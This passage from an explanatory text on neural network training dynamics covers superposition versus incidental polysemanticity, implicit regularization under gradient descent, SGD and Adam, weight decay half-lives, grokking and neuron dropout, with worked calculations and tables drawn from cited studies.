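The L1 penalty weakens the objection for features that have already settled on the same neuron. Suppose training gives one of them a small weight, ε, on an empty neuron. This reduces the error on inputs that contain both features by an amount proportional to ε², but increases the penalty in proportion to ε. For small enough ε, the increase in the penalty exceeds the reduction in error, so gradient descent pushes the new weight back to zero. More training wouldn't separate the features, even if they sometimes occurred together. Joint occurrences could prevent the pairing only earlier in training, while both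 features still have weights on other neurons.

*Incidental polysemanticity* acknowledges a more serious limitation, which is that developers rarely use L1 penalties on activations in modern networks. The effect of these penalties also varies. In the toy networks of Jermyn and colleagues, weaker L1 penalties led to more polysemantic neurons. This is compatible with the result in *Incidental polysemanticity*, since a penalty can stop features from spreading over many neurons and still preserve the collisions that remain.

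Jermyn and colleagues also trained a network without the penalty but with negative starting biases. It had about as many single-feature neurons as their best network with the penalty, and its loss was at least as low. In that toy model, the amount of sharing depended partly on the network's starting values, and low loss didn't require the more polysemantic solutions.

### Telling the two apart in a real model

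Shi and colleagues conclude that both explanations are right in the settings where researchers have tested them, but that nobody has measured how much each contributes in a trained model. They propose measuring a layer's packing degree, the number of overlapping features per dimension that a single decoder can recover accurately. If a layer with 1,000 dimensions had 1,500 such features, its packing degree would be 1.5. Any value above 1 would establish superposition for those features, because they couldn't all have separate dimensions.

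They found no measurement of packing degree for a trained network. Measuring it would require an independently justified list of the network's features, a decoder, and an acceptable level of error. Failing to recover enough features wouldn't rule out superposition, since another decoder might succeed. Even a packing degree of 1.5 wouldn't explain why training produced the overlap, and some of the sharing could still be accidental.

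The way a feature is spread over neurons can also help distinguish superposition from accidental sharing. Under the L1 penalty, accidental sharing puts each feature on a single neuron. Shi and colleagues describe a study of the Pythia language models by Gurnee and colleagues (2023), in which individual neurons responded to a particular compound word but also to unrelated phrases. Summing the activations of three such neurons distinguished the compound almost perfectly from the other phrases. This looks more like superposition than accidental sharing, although the researchers didn't show that the layer had more features than neurons.

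Comparing separately trained models can test the role of chance. If two features share a neuron in one run of a model with 1,000 neurons, they have only about a 1 in 2,000 chance of sharing one again in a run with an independent random start. Gong, Lai and colleagues found in *Signal in the Noise* that patterns of interference between apparently unrelated features recur across models with different designs and training. Independent accidents can't easily explain this, and superposition doesn't require the same pairs to recur, so the result suggests that something in the data influences which features overlap.

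Some of that overlap may come from the words themselves. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) warns that a neuron can seem to represent several concepts when it responds to one word with several meanings. A neuron that detects the word "bank", for example, would be active in texts about both rivers and money. Separate models trained on English could easily share this overlap even with no shortage of dimensions. The interference in *Signal in the Noise* is also between features from sparse autoencoders, which can split or merge the features a network actually uses.

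Varying the width of a network would test more directly whether lack of space causes the sharing. If it does, sharing should no longer be needed once there are as many neurons as useful features. Accidental sharing should continue well beyond that point and halve each time the number of neurons doubles. Researchers can count the useful features in advance in a toy network, but a wider layer in a language model may also learn rare features that the narrower one dropped, so adding neurons doesn't guarantee that any are spare.

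## What the optimizer chooses when the loss does not

Many settings of a network's weights usually give the same loss. The starting weights, the step size and the optimizer, which is the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, help determine which of these settings training reaches. Implicit regularization is an optimizer's tendency to reach some of these solutions rather than others, even though no term in the loss favors them. If one solution contains a structure and another with the same loss doesn't, the loss alone can't explain why a network has the structure.

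Suppose two weights have to add up to 2, and the loss is L = ½(w₁ + w₂ − 2)². Gradient descent moves their sum to 2 but never changes their difference, because no gradient acts on it, as in the earlier network with weights a and b. The table shows three runs, and in each the starting weights add up to 0. The last column gives the loss if a researcher sets w₂ to zero after training.

| Start | End | Final loss | Loss without w₂ |
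|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (1, 1) | 0 | ½ |
| (1, −1) | (2, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| (3, −3) | (4, −2) | 0 | 2 |

The three runs have identical loss curves, but ablating w₂ would make it look useful in the first network, useless in the second and vital in the third, where it only cancels an excess in w₁. These differences come only from the networks' starting weights.

Gradient descent moves straight towards the line of exact fits here, so it ends at the exact fit nearest to its start. From (0, 0), that is also the exact fit with the smallest weights. This result depends on starting at zero, and it is a simple case of implicit regularization because the loss itself does not favour small weights.

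### The effect of finite steps

In this example the step size affects how quickly training reaches an exact fit, but not which one it reaches. In most networks it affects both. Barrett and Dherin (2020), in *Implicit Gradient Regularization*, showed that gradient descent with step size η approximately follows gradient flow on a modified loss,

L + (η/4)‖∇L‖²,

where ‖∇L‖² is the sum of the squared slopes.

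The correction comes from comparing one step of gradient descent with gradient flow, the smooth path it approximates. Let g be the gradient, and let H be the matrix that describes how each slope changes as each weight changes. Gradient flow for a time η changes the weights by about −ηg + ½η²Hg, because the slopes change along the way. A single step uses only the slopes at its starting point, so it changes the weights by −ηg. The gradient of the added term is ½ηHg, so descending that term for a time η contributes −½η²Hg, which cancels the difference.

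For the two weights that add up to 2, ‖∇L‖² equals 4L, so the modified loss is (1 + η)L and leads to the same endpoint. The result is different for a model that multiplies its two weights, which Barrett and Dherin also studied. If the target product is 1, the loss is ½(ab − 1)² and ‖∇L‖² is 2(a² + b²)L. At any given loss, the correction is smaller when the weights are smaller.

The effect is easy to calculate. Gradient flow leaves a² − b² unchanged, but each finite step multiplies it by 1 − η²(ab − 1)², which brings the two weights closer in size. Starting from a = 2 and b = 0 gives these results:

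| Step size | Final a | Final b | a² + b² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient flow | 2.06 | 0.49 | 4.47 |
| 0.1 | 2.04 | 0.49 | 4.42 |
| 0.4 | 1.83 | 0.55 | 3.65 |

Gradient descent can favor one solution over others that fit the training data equally well. Barrett and Dherin argue that its finite steps act as an implicit penalty on large loss gradients, and that this penalty grows with step size. In image classifiers, they found that larger steps led to flatter solutions, where small changes to the weights raise the loss less, and to higher test accuracy. Adding the penalty to the loss explicitly also raised test accuracy, which supports their explanation.

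We can extend the multiplying model to two neurons to see which structures this preference might favour. The output is now a₁b₁ + a₂b₂, where each b is a neuron's incoming weight and each a its outgoing weight. The correction is again proportional to the sum of the squared weights. For an output of 1, that sum is 2 whether one neuron produces the whole output with both its weights at 1 or the two neurons share it equally with all four weights at √½. The correction therefore does not favour merging duplicates. But it does penalize a neuron with an incoming weight of 1 and an outgoing weight of 0, because that neuron adds 1 to the sum and nothing to the output.

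The idea that this preference shapes circuits in language models is only a conjecture. Barrett and Dherin's theory covers gradient descent on the full dataset with moderate step sizes. The correction also disappears wherever the gradient is zero, so it can influence which exact fit training reaches but can't move the network from one exact fit to another.

### Noise from small batches

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the gradient from small random batches, can keep moving after it reaches an exact solution. If the labels are noisy, each batch still gives a nonzero gradient even when the average over all the data is zero.

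*Learning the identity* (Arditi, Xie and colleagues, 2026) studied this in networks that only have to copy their input. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix W and adds the result to the input, so setting all the weights to zero solves the task. But two layers can also solve it if the first applies any invertible matrix overall and the second applies its inverse.

With a single number as input, the first layer multiplies it by m and the second by 1/m. Every m gives the same average loss. The average squared length of the gradient on one noisy example, however, is proportional to

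m² + 1/m²,

which is 2 at m = 1 and about 16 at m = 4. Averaging the finite-step correction over batches adds a multiple of this quantity to the loss. In the experiments, SGD quickly reached an exact solution and then drifted slowly to m = 1 or m = −1, where the quantity is smallest.

With 16-dimensional inputs and equal noise in every direction, the first layer of the trained network came close to a pure rotation or reflection, which the second layer reversed. When the noise was unequal, the first layer also stretched each direction in proportion to the fourth root of its noise variance, so a direction with 16 times the variance of another gets twice the stretch. Adding weight decay reduced the stretching but didn't remove it.

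These layers are a clear example of structure that gives no benefit. Yet ablating only the first would make it look essential, because the second would reverse a transformation that never happened.

Arditi and colleagues got the opposite result when they replaced each W with a product of two trainable matrices, A and B, which changes how the network stores its weights but not the functions it can compute. The products collapsed towards zero even without weight decay. Each matrix's slopes contain the other matrix as a factor, so when both are zero, noise in the labels can't move either of them. They also saw a collapse in networks that applied a ReLU between B and A, a design closer to the neuron blocks of a transformer.

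So the same noise can preserve an unnecessary transformation or remove it, depending on how the weights enter the computation. The theory identifies which solutions minimise the correction but doesn't prove that SGD reaches them. The experiments used small networks, fresh data at every step, a constant step size and no momentum.

### Adam and outlier dimensions

Developers train most language models with Adam or one of its variants rather than plain SGD. Adam divides each weight's update by a running measure of the size of that weight's recent slopes. *On the Implicit Bias of Adam* (2023) applies Barrett and Dherin's kind of analysis to Adam and a related optimizer, RMSProp.

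Adam's division alone can change which solution training reaches. Suppose w₁ + 3w₂ has to equal 2. The slope for w₂ is always three times the slope for w₁, so gradient descent from zero moves w₂ three times as far and ends at (0.2, 0.6). Adam's division cancels the factor of three, so both weights move equally and end at (0.5, 0.5). If we described the weights using rotated axes, with one axis along the gradient, Adam would reach the same point as gradient descent. Adam's endpoint therefore depends on the choice of axes, unlike gradient descent's.

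This may help explain outlier dimensions, which are single dimensions of the residual stream with much larger activations than the rest. Rotating the residual stream, and adjusting the matrices that read from it and write to it to match, would leave the network's output almost unchanged. The loss therefore depends little on whether large activations line up with single dimensions, but Adam treats single dimensions differently from other directions. So do the normalization layers in many transformers, which rescale each dimension by its own learned weight.

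The argument shows only that Adam could contribute to outlier dimensions. A direct test would be to train the same model with an optimizer whose updates don't depend on the choice of coordinate axes and check whether the outliers still appear.

### One function, many representations

Networks can compute the same function with very different activations. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out how much the hidden activations of a two-layer linear network, ŷ = W₂W₁x, can vary without changing the function it computes. For any invertible matrix Q, replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ changes the hidden activations but not the output.

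To show how little the task restricts those activations, they chose weights for a network that had to place a set of items in a hierarchy. The network solved the task perfectly, while the items' hidden activations, plotted as points, formed the shape of an elephant. They also changed the activations of a digit-recognising ReLU network on 1,024 images so that the activations together looked like a picture of two elephants. The network's predicted labels stayed the same across the training set.

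A researcher can also add neurons with arbitrary incoming weights and no outgoing weights. These neurons might respond to something recognisable, which a probe could detect, but ablating them would not change the output.

Braun and colleagues found that a linear network's hidden activations must reflect the task if the network is to be robust to noise in its weights, because this robustness requires both the hidden activations and the outgoing weights to be small. Low error on new data and robustness to noise in the inputs don't force the activations to reflect the task. In the network that multiplies by m and then by 1/m, small random changes to the two weights produce an average squared error proportional to m² + 1/m². The same quantity determined where SGD drifted, which suggests one way that ordinary training could favour orderly representations.

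Braun and colleagues built the elephants deliberately, so they show what is possible rather than what training is likely to produce. When the digit network was first trained from small random weights, its representations reflected the task. Still, the result shows that we can't infer what a network's hidden activations look like from its performance alone, even when that performance is perfect.

### Features that take up more room than others

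Ordinary training can also make a network represent some features more strongly than others that it uses just as much. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained small networks to compute two properties of 32 binary inputs. The easy property was the value of one input, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. Each property had its own output, so both mattered equally for the task.

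The researchers measured a feature's strength as the share of the variance in the activations that its value accounts for. The networks reached perfect test accuracy on both properties, but the easy one accounted for far more of the variance in the last hidden layer. A plot of the activations along the two directions with the most variance showed two clusters that depended only on the easy property, so someone who relied on that plot could have missed that the network had also learned the other property.

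The order of learning explains only part of this. When networks were trained on the hard property first, the gap narrowed, but the easy property still dominated. Similar biases appeared in image networks and transformers, though some combinations of design, optimizer and task weakened or reversed them.

In ordinary runs, the easy feature kept growing long after the network had fully learned it, especially while performance on the hard property was improving fastest. This growth may still have lowered the loss, since a stronger feature can make correct answers more confident. The experiment does show that a feature's strength is a poor guide to its importance.

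### Two ways to draw a skull

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks that draw the same skull, one evolved and one trained by SGD. The evolved network came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred images by repeatedly choosing the ones they liked. A small network draws each image by taking a pixel's coordinates and outputting its colour, and an evolutionary algorithm changed both the weights and the wiring of these networks. Kumar and colleagues converted the evolved network into an equivalent layered network, then trained a second network of the same design by SGD.

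Each neuron's activation across all the pixels is an image, so we can see everything the neuron does. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appeared early and persisted through the layers. The SGD network had a patchwork of irregular patterns and wasn't symmetric until the output. Changing a single weight in the evolved network could open the skull's mouth or close one eye, while similar changes in the SGD network produced meaningless distortions.

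Kumar and colleagues call the SGD network's organisation a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because the network uses a separate part for each side of the skull to do the same job, and entangled because jobs that should be independent affect each other. The duplicated parts may still be useful, since ablating one could spoil its side of the picture. They are unnecessary only in the sense that another network does the same job with shared parts.

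The difference between the networks remained when Kumar and colleagues examined the main directions of variation and when they changed many weights at once in random directions. They ran these checks because the patterns might look irregular only in single neurons and be more orderly in combinations of neurons.

It is harder to say whether SGD causes the difference. Kumar and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which the same evolutionary algorithm had to match a fixed target image without human guidance. It produced networks with many more neurons and connections than the originals, which suggests that aiming directly at one target matters more than SGD. People using Picbreeder found symmetric shapes long before anything that looked like a skull, so later images could build on that symmetry.

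The wiring also matters. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) kept an evolved network's sparse wiring, randomised its other weights and retrained it with Adam. Many of the resulting features were symmetric, though the network was less orderly than the original. They also trained dense networks, then repeatedly removed neurons that closely resembled others in the same layer, retraining after each round. This cut one network from 5,477 weights to 343, and its remaining features became much more symmetric. Three standard pruning methods, stopped at the same number of weights, didn't have this effect.

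Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, showed that gradient descent can find more regular solutions even without removing connections. They trained a second network to compress and reconstruct the first network's activations, and penalised the first network for activations that the second reconstructed badly. The penalised network drew nearly the same butterfly as an ordinary network, but used visibly more regular features. Because the penalty changes what training minimises, this isn't evidence about which solutions gradient descent finds without it.

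The choice of target may also favour the evolved networks. Each image was the output of a small evolved network, so a compact solution must exist. A photograph might have no equally compact solution. Do and colleagues found orderly features for some images outside Picbreeder, but the results were weaker for scenes with complex backgrounds.

Internal differences that don't affect the current output can still matter later. *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) repeatedly fine-tuned both kinds of network on variations of their original task. Over 20 cycles, the networks with orderly representations lost a little of their original performance, while the SGD networks lost theirs much faster. The SGD networks forgot much less when the variation suited their internal organisation. The loss on the original image couldn't have revealed this difference. In Sakana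 AI's *The AI Picbreeder Experiment*, AI agents replaced the human users. A skull they evolved also changed more smoothly under perturbation than one optimised by gradient descent.

Kumar and colleagues suspect that large language models also have fractured representations, but the evidence is indirect. They point out that GPT-3 could add pens and pencils but not chickens and ducks. Separate circuits for the two sums could cause that error, but so could a single unreliable circuit. A network trained on one image also cannot learn from other examples that skulls are symmetric, and Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that training on many skulls might produce a more unified representation.

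### Structure that was there before training

Some of the structure that researchers find in a trained network doesn't need training. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied sparse autoencoders to Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. They compared the trained models with versions that had random weights. Some of these versions were saved before the first training step. For others, they replaced each trained weight matrix with random numbers with the same mean and variance.

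A separate language model wrote a description of each feature from examples of text that activated it, then used the description to judge which marked tokens activated the feature. The scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped in the largest model and were further apart in the smallest. In a control that gave tokens a new random representation every time they occurred, scores fell almost to chance.

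Random weights can preserve structure already in the text. Suppose they turn each token into a random vector with 4,096 dimensions. The cosine similarity between two such vectors is typically about 1/√4,096, or 0.016, so the vectors are almost at right angles. The direction of the vector for "cat" then works as a nearly perfect detector for that word, though the network was never trained to detect it. Heap and colleagues also found signs in toy models that random networks can make activations sparser than their inputs, but they leave open which effect matters more in transformers.

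In trained models, however, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, which suggests that they represented something more abstract than particular words. Most features in the random models responded to only one or a few tokens at every depth. Heap and colleagues conclude only that a high average score doesn't establish that training built the features, not that sparse autoencoders find nothing real in trained models.

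Probes can mislead in the same way. Lampinen and colleagues could read their easy feature from the last hidden layer of an untrained network with at least 98% accuracy. Successfully probing only the trained network would therefore have given no evidence that training built the feature, although training did make it much stronger.

Comparing the network with an untrained copy is an easy way to check such claims, but how useful the comparison is depends on the data. Heap and colleagues cite work on transformers trained on chess games, where sparse autoencoders recovered much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. They suggest this is because a useful chess concept, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, need not be rare in the way a particular word is, so the data has less ready-made structure for random weights to preserve.

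## How fast training removes what it does not need

Gradient descent weakens a structure only if doing so lowers the loss, so it leaves a structure unchanged if it is harmless and useless, because the gradients for its weights are zero. Suppose a neuron detects French text, but all its outgoing weights are zero. The gradient for each incoming weight is also zero, because it has the outgoing weights as a factor. The detector therefore stays, whether training built it or it came from the random starting weights. If the detector raised the loss, gradient descent would push against it.

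Removing a useless structure therefore takes weight decay, noise, or other learning that changes the same weights. Only weight decay shrinks an unused weight at a predictable rate. Noise from small batches can't move a weight that never affects the output, since its slope is zero on every batch. But if a weight has small effects that average out to zero, each batch pushes it in a random direction, and many pushes can scramble a structure that depends on precisely coordinated weights. Learning something else can destroy a structure much faster, but can also strengthen it, as in hitchhiking.

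### The half-life of an unused weight

AdamW, a common variant of Adam, applies weight decay separately from the gradient. Its update for a single weight is

w_new = (1 − ηλ)w − ηm/(√v + ε),

where η is the learning rate (the step size) and λ is the strength of the decay. The running averages of the weight's slope and squared slope are m and v, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If the slope is always zero, the last term vanishes and the weight shrinks by a factor of 1 − ηλ at each step. After t steps, the fraction left is about e^(−ηλt), so the half-life is 0.693/(ηλ) steps.

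| | Long training run | Short fine-tuning run |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate η | 0.0003 | 0.00001 |
| Decay λ | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Half-life | 23,000 steps | 693,000 steps |
| Length of run | 100,000 steps | 1,000 steps |
| Fraction left at the end | 5% | 99.9% |

A long training run at a constant learning rate removes most of an unused weight. Fine-tuning, which briefly continues the training of a finished model, removes almost none of it. If a structure's effect depends on the product of two unused weights, the effect fades twice as fast as either weight.

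Wang and Aitchison (2024) show in *How to set AdamW's weight decay as you scale model and dataset size* that each weight under AdamW is a moving average of its past updates. An update made t steps ago counts e^(−ηλt) times as much as a new one. The timescale of this average is 1/(ηλ), or about 33,000 steps in the long training run above. Useful weights decay too, so a structure stays at full strength only if new updates keep rebuilding it.

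Training on more data doesn't necessarily shrink unused weights further. In experiments on image classifiers and a language model with 124 million weights, Wang and Aitchison found that the best timescale for weight decay stayed roughly constant when measured in passes through the dataset. A larger dataset has more steps per pass, so the best λ is smaller. If developers reduce λ to match and keep the number of passes the same, the same fraction of an unused weight remains at the end of training.

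### Learning-rate schedules and normalization layers

Developers usually lower the learning rate during training but keep λ fixed, which slows removal. Suppose the learning rate falls from 0.0003 to 0.00003 along a cosine curve over a run of 100,000 steps. Its average is then 0.000165, so 19% of an unused weight remains at the end, compared with 5% if the rate had stayed at 0.0003. The weight shrinks by only about 3% in the last 10,000 steps, so a structure that becomes useless late in training will still be almost intact when training ends.

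Normalization layers can hide the effects of weight decay. Batch normalization, for example, rescales each neuron's activation to a standard size. If all the neuron's incoming weights halve, the rescaled activation stays the same, and a probe can read the feature as well as before. Wang and Aitchison call a network scale-invariant if multiplying all its weights by the same positive number does not change its output. In such a network, decay weakens an unused structure only relative to structures that the gradient keeps rebuilding.

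Wang and Aitchison didn't apply weight decay to the normalization layers' weights, and according to *Grokking Can Be Steered*, most current training code applies it only to weight matrices. An unused weight in a normalization layer then never shrinks.

### How much benefit a structure needs to survive

Weight decay can also remove structures that help a little. The threshold is easiest to calculate for plain gradient descent with an L2 penalty, which adds ½λ times the sum of the squared weights to the loss. Suppose a neuron has an incoming weight a and an outgoing weight b, and the best value for their product is 1. The loss with the penalty is

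½c(ab − 1)² + ½λ(a² + b²),

where c sets how much the neuron matters. Removing a neuron whose product is 1 raises the original loss by ½c.

For any given product p, the penalty is smallest when a and b are equal, and it is then λp. A small increase in p therefore reduces the original loss at a rate of c(1 − p) and raises the penalty at a rate of λ. These balance at

p = 1 − λ/c.

If c is 10 times λ, the neuron keeps 90% of its strength, and if c is twice λ, it keeps half. If c is no larger than λ, the lowest total loss is at p = 0, and the neuron disappears. Removal can be slow when c is just below λ, because once the neuron is weak, its weights shrink at a rate proportional to λ − c. A neuron with c = 0.9λ fades a tenth as fast as a useless one.

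In the earlier example, the feature for an unusual file format lowers the average loss by 0.000002 nats. This makes c 0.000004 in this model, so a λ of 0.00001 would remove the feature even though it is useful.

The threshold is sharp because the neuron's effect is the product of two weights. If a structure has a single weight, w, the total loss ½c(w − 1)² + ½λw² is lowest at w = c/(c + λ), so a small benefit leaves a weak structure rather than none.

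*The staircase property* (Abbe, Boix-Adsera and colleagues, 2021) proves a result in which a similar penalty keeps neurons blank. In its example, the inputs are randomly 1 or −1, and the network must output x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃. A neuron that receives only x₂ and a constant could learn to output x₂, but x₂ by itself is uncorrelated with the target, so learning it can't reduce the error and the neuron outputs nothing. A neuron that receives x₁ and a constant does learn x₁, and a later neuron can then combine x₁ and x₂. The algorithm trains one neuron at a time and rounds small weights to zero, so it removes unneeded weights more thoroughly than ordinary training would.

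### What Adam's normalized step changes

Adam divides by the typical size of recent slopes, so this balance between benefit and decay no longer holds. What happens instead depends on whether the decay is applied before or after the division.

An L2 penalty adds λw to the slope before Adam divides the slope's running average by its typical size. If the rest of the slope is zero and λw is much larger than ε, both quantities are about λw, so λ cancels and the weight moves towards zero by about η per step. At η = 0.0003, a weight of 0.03 disappears in about 100 steps, even if λ is small. It takes longer if the running averages still contain larger slopes from earlier in training.

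AdamW applies the decay after the division, so a tiny benefit can preserve a weight. If the slope is tiny but has the same value on every batch, m/√v is 1, and the gradient moves the weight by η per step, as a large slope would. The decay shrinks the weight by ηλw per step, so the two balance when w reaches 1/λ, or 10 for λ = 0.1. If the slope is mostly noise and its average is only 1% of its typical size, they balance at w = 0.1. Whether a weight survives under AdamW therefore depends more on how consistent its benefit is across batches than on how large the benefit is. This fails when the slopes are much smaller than ε, because the division then no longer normalizes them.

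### Grokking and its cleanup phase

In grokking, a network first memorizes its training examples and only much later learns to handle new ones. Nanda, Chan and colleagues studied grokking in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), using a one-layer transformer that learned addition modulo 113. They trained the transformer with AdamW on 30% of the possible input pairs.

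The finished network represents each number as angles on a circle and adds the angles, using waves of five frequencies. The researchers tracked this circuit through training by measuring the loss at many checkpoints, once with only those frequencies kept in the output and once with only those removed.

| Phase | Epochs | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0 to 1,400 | Training loss fell, but test loss stayed high |
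| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | The general circuit grew and memorization weakened, with little change in either loss |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | The sum of squared weights fell sharply, and test loss suddenly dropped |

Each epoch was a single step, with η = 0.001 and λ = 1, so the half-life of an unused weight was 693 steps. The cleanup phase lasted 4,600 steps, long enough for decay to shrink such a weight to 1% of its original size. With the settings of the long run above, the same reduction would take about 150,000 steps.

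Circuit formation lasted more than 11 half-lives, so decay alone would have wiped out the memorized solution before cleanup began. It probably survived because it was still lowering the training loss, so the gradient kept rebuilding it. The memorized solution therefore became dispensable only as the general circuit replaced it in lowering the loss. This means cleanup isn't an example of training being slow to remove a structure that had been useless for thousands of steps.

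Even with this strong decay, the matrix that represents the input numbers still had substantial weights at a sixth frequency, which later parts of the network hardly used. Ablating frequencies other than the main five didn't harm performance. Over 40,000 steps, decay alone would have reduced an unused weight to e^(−40) of its original size, so something must have kept renewing the weights at the sixth frequency. A tiny but consistent gradient could do this under AdamW, though Nanda and colleagues didn't test that explanation.

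Their networks didn't grok without weight decay or another form of regularization. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) found the same three phases on a more general family of tasks, in networks trained with dropout.

### Competition between circuits

*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah et al., 2023) explains why the general circuit replaces memorization even though both fit the training data. A circuit is more efficient if it produces equally confident answers with smaller weights. Weight decay penalizes large weights, so training can lower the total loss by strengthening the efficient circuit and weakening the memorizing one. Grokking also requires the efficient circuit to be slower to learn, because otherwise the network would generalize from the start.

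A small calculation shows that the less efficient circuit doesn't always vanish. Suppose one circuit produces three times as much output as another from weights of the same size. If each circuit's strength depends on a single weight, the sum of squared weights needed for a given output is smallest when 90% of the output comes from the efficient circuit and 10% from the other. If each strength is the product of two weights, the sum is smallest when all of the output comes from the efficient circuit. Varma and colleagues prove that both outcomes can occur in their own simplified model.

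Their theory also predicts that memorization should be more efficient than the general circuit on small enough datasets, because a memorizing circuit needs larger weights for every extra example and a general circuit doesn't. To test this, the researchers took networks that had already generalized and kept training them on only part of the data. Below a critical dataset size, test accuracy fell from 100% to near zero, an effect they call ungrokking. The strength of the weight decay hardly affected the result. The general circuit still gave the right answers on all the remaining training data, but training dismantled it because memorization could fit that data with smaller weights.

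Near the critical size, the two circuits should be about equally efficient and might coexist. At least 6 of 200 runs ended with intermediate test accuracy, such as 83%.

These successful predictions are good evidence for the theory, which Barez and colleagues still present as an explanation of grokking in their 2026 review. But grokking can occur without weight decay, though usually more slowly. Varma and colleagues suggest that implicit regularization may play a similar role in those cases. The theory is also harder to apply to language models, where many circuits each contribute a little and none fits the training data perfectly by itself.

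Weight decay may help to build the general circuit as well as remove the memorized one. *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking* (Tian, 2025) analyses two-layer networks in which the output layer first fits the data using random hidden features. Without decay, the error then shrinks to zero and the hidden neurons receive no further gradient. Decay keeps the output weights slightly too small, which leaves an error roughly proportional to the decay strength λ for the hidden neurons to learn from. In one experiment on modular addition, networks grokked with λ = 0.0002 but not with λ = 0.

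### How many neurons stay in use

The size of the final circuit depends on the learning rule, and the experiments in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, from November 2026, help to explain why. Most of them used networks with two hidden layers of 256 neurons, trained on modular addition with a divisor of 31. If a_j is the length of neuron j's list of outgoing weights, the effective number of neurons in a layer is

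(Σ a_j)² / Σ a_j².

The effective number of neurons equals 256 if all the neurons have equally strong outgoing weights and 1 if only one neuron has nonzero outgoing weights. Adam with an L2 penalty left about 154 effective neurons in the first hidden layer. About 84 neurons were nearly unused, with outgoing weights less than a tenth as strong as the layer's average.

The researchers suspected that neurons drop out when their gradients are small compared with the decay. To test this, they rescaled the gradients to be the same size for every neuron in the layer, and separately rescaled each neuron's decay. The table gives averages over five runs.

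| Gradient | Decay | Effective neurons | Nearly unused | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 155 | 84 | 99.5% |
| Equalized | Ordinary | 254 | 0 | 97.6% |
| Ordinary | Weaker for neurons with small gradients | 254 | 0 | 97.9% |
| Equalized | Rescaled to keep the original ratios | 147 | 92 | 99.6% |

Rescaling the decay alone had the same effect as equalizing the gradients, but equalizing the gradients without changing their ratio to the decay had almost no effect. This is strong evidence that the ratio controls which neurons stay in use, so a neuron can fall out of use even if it could have contributed.

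Most neurons that dropped out did so quickly. All 256 were in use when the networks had fitted the training data, by epoch 100. By the time the networks generalized, at epochs 1,250 to 1,500, the effective number had fallen to between 151 and 172. With the same learning rate η and weight decay λ, both 0.001, AdamW would shrink a weight with no gradient by only about 0.14% over 1,400 steps. In these experiments, AdamW networks grokked within 20,000 epochs only with λ raised to 1.

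The removal then stopped, and the ordinary networks still had about 155 effective neurons after 200,000 epochs. Switching such a network to equalized gradients raised the number above 243 within 300 epochs. The opposite switch took much longer to have an effect. After 30,000 epochs, the number had fallen only to about 170 and was still declining. The number of neurons in use can therefore depend on earlier training conditions long after those conditions have changed.

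AdamW can also leave neurons unused if their gradients become small enough. In a transformer with 4,096 neurons in its MLP block, typical gradients eventually fell far below AdamW's ε, and the effective number of neurons was only 61% of the total. Reducing ε for neurons with small gradients raised this share to 98%.

Nearly unused neurons can help with later learning. Networks that had learned addition with the ordinary rule took about 650 epochs to learn subtraction, but about 1,200 if the researchers first deleted the nearly unused neurons. The deletion hadn't reduced accuracy on addition.

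The researchers also trained a language model with 30 million weights on children's stories. Adam with an L2 penalty left 24% of its MLP neurons nearly unused. Balancing each neuron's decay against its gradient cut this to 1.3% and lowered the loss on new text from 1.378 to 1.367, so the ordinary penalty had probably suppressed some neurons that could have helped. AdamW left only 0.9% nearly unused and reached a loss of 1.330. Some of the other 99.1% may still have been useless, because a neuron can have strong outgoing weights and make no difference to the loss.

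## Circuits that helped earlier in training

Some structures may be useless in a finished network because they did their work earlier in training. Naomi Saphra suggested this about class-selective neurons in image classifiers. Calling such a structure a vestigial circuit makes three claims, and each needs its own evidence:

- It had a past benefit, so ablating it at some earlier checkpoint raises the loss.
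- It has no present benefit, so ablating it at the final checkpoint doesn't raise the loss.
- It persists, so the final network still carries out the circuit's computation.

The French detector described earlier, whose outgoing weights are zero, would be vestigial if those weights had once helped predict French words and then shrunk to zero after another neuron learned to predict them better.

Showing that a circuit is vestigial requires checking that it still exists. If a head has stopped doing its old job, ablating it may leave the loss unchanged even though no vestigial circuit remains. The memorized solution in grokking is not an example of a vestigial circuit, because it helped at first but disappeared after it stopped being useful.

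### Subject-verb agreement in Pythia

Yao and colleagues followed the agreement circuit through 143,000 training steps in Pythia-1b and in ten runs of the smaller Pythia-410m. They counted a pair of sentences as correct only if the model preferred the right verb after both the singular and the plural subject. At step 512, every model preferred singular verbs whatever the subject, and all scored below 2%. Pythia-1b scored 99.0% at step 2,000 and 94.8% at the end of training. The median for the smaller models fell from 96.9% to 91.7% over the same period.

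The circuit behind this fairly stable behaviour kept changing. Besides necessity, the researchers measured each component's sufficiency. They replaced its activation with its activation on the matching sentence that had the other kind of subject, such as "The keys to the cabinet", and measured how far the model's preference moved towards the other verb. A score of 100% means the replacement had as much effect as changing the subject.

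The table gives the lower of the two scores for three heads in Pythia-1b. Head 15.7 means head 7 in layer 15. The last column gives the number of top-ranked neurons at the subject's position needed to reach 50% on both measures.

| Step | Head 15.7 | Head 15.2 | Head 13.7 | Subject neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 49.4% | 30.7% | under 4% | 555 |
| 8,000 | 42.8% | 18.0% | 21.6% | 42 |
| 18,000 | 24.5% | 15.1% | 41.1% | 21 |
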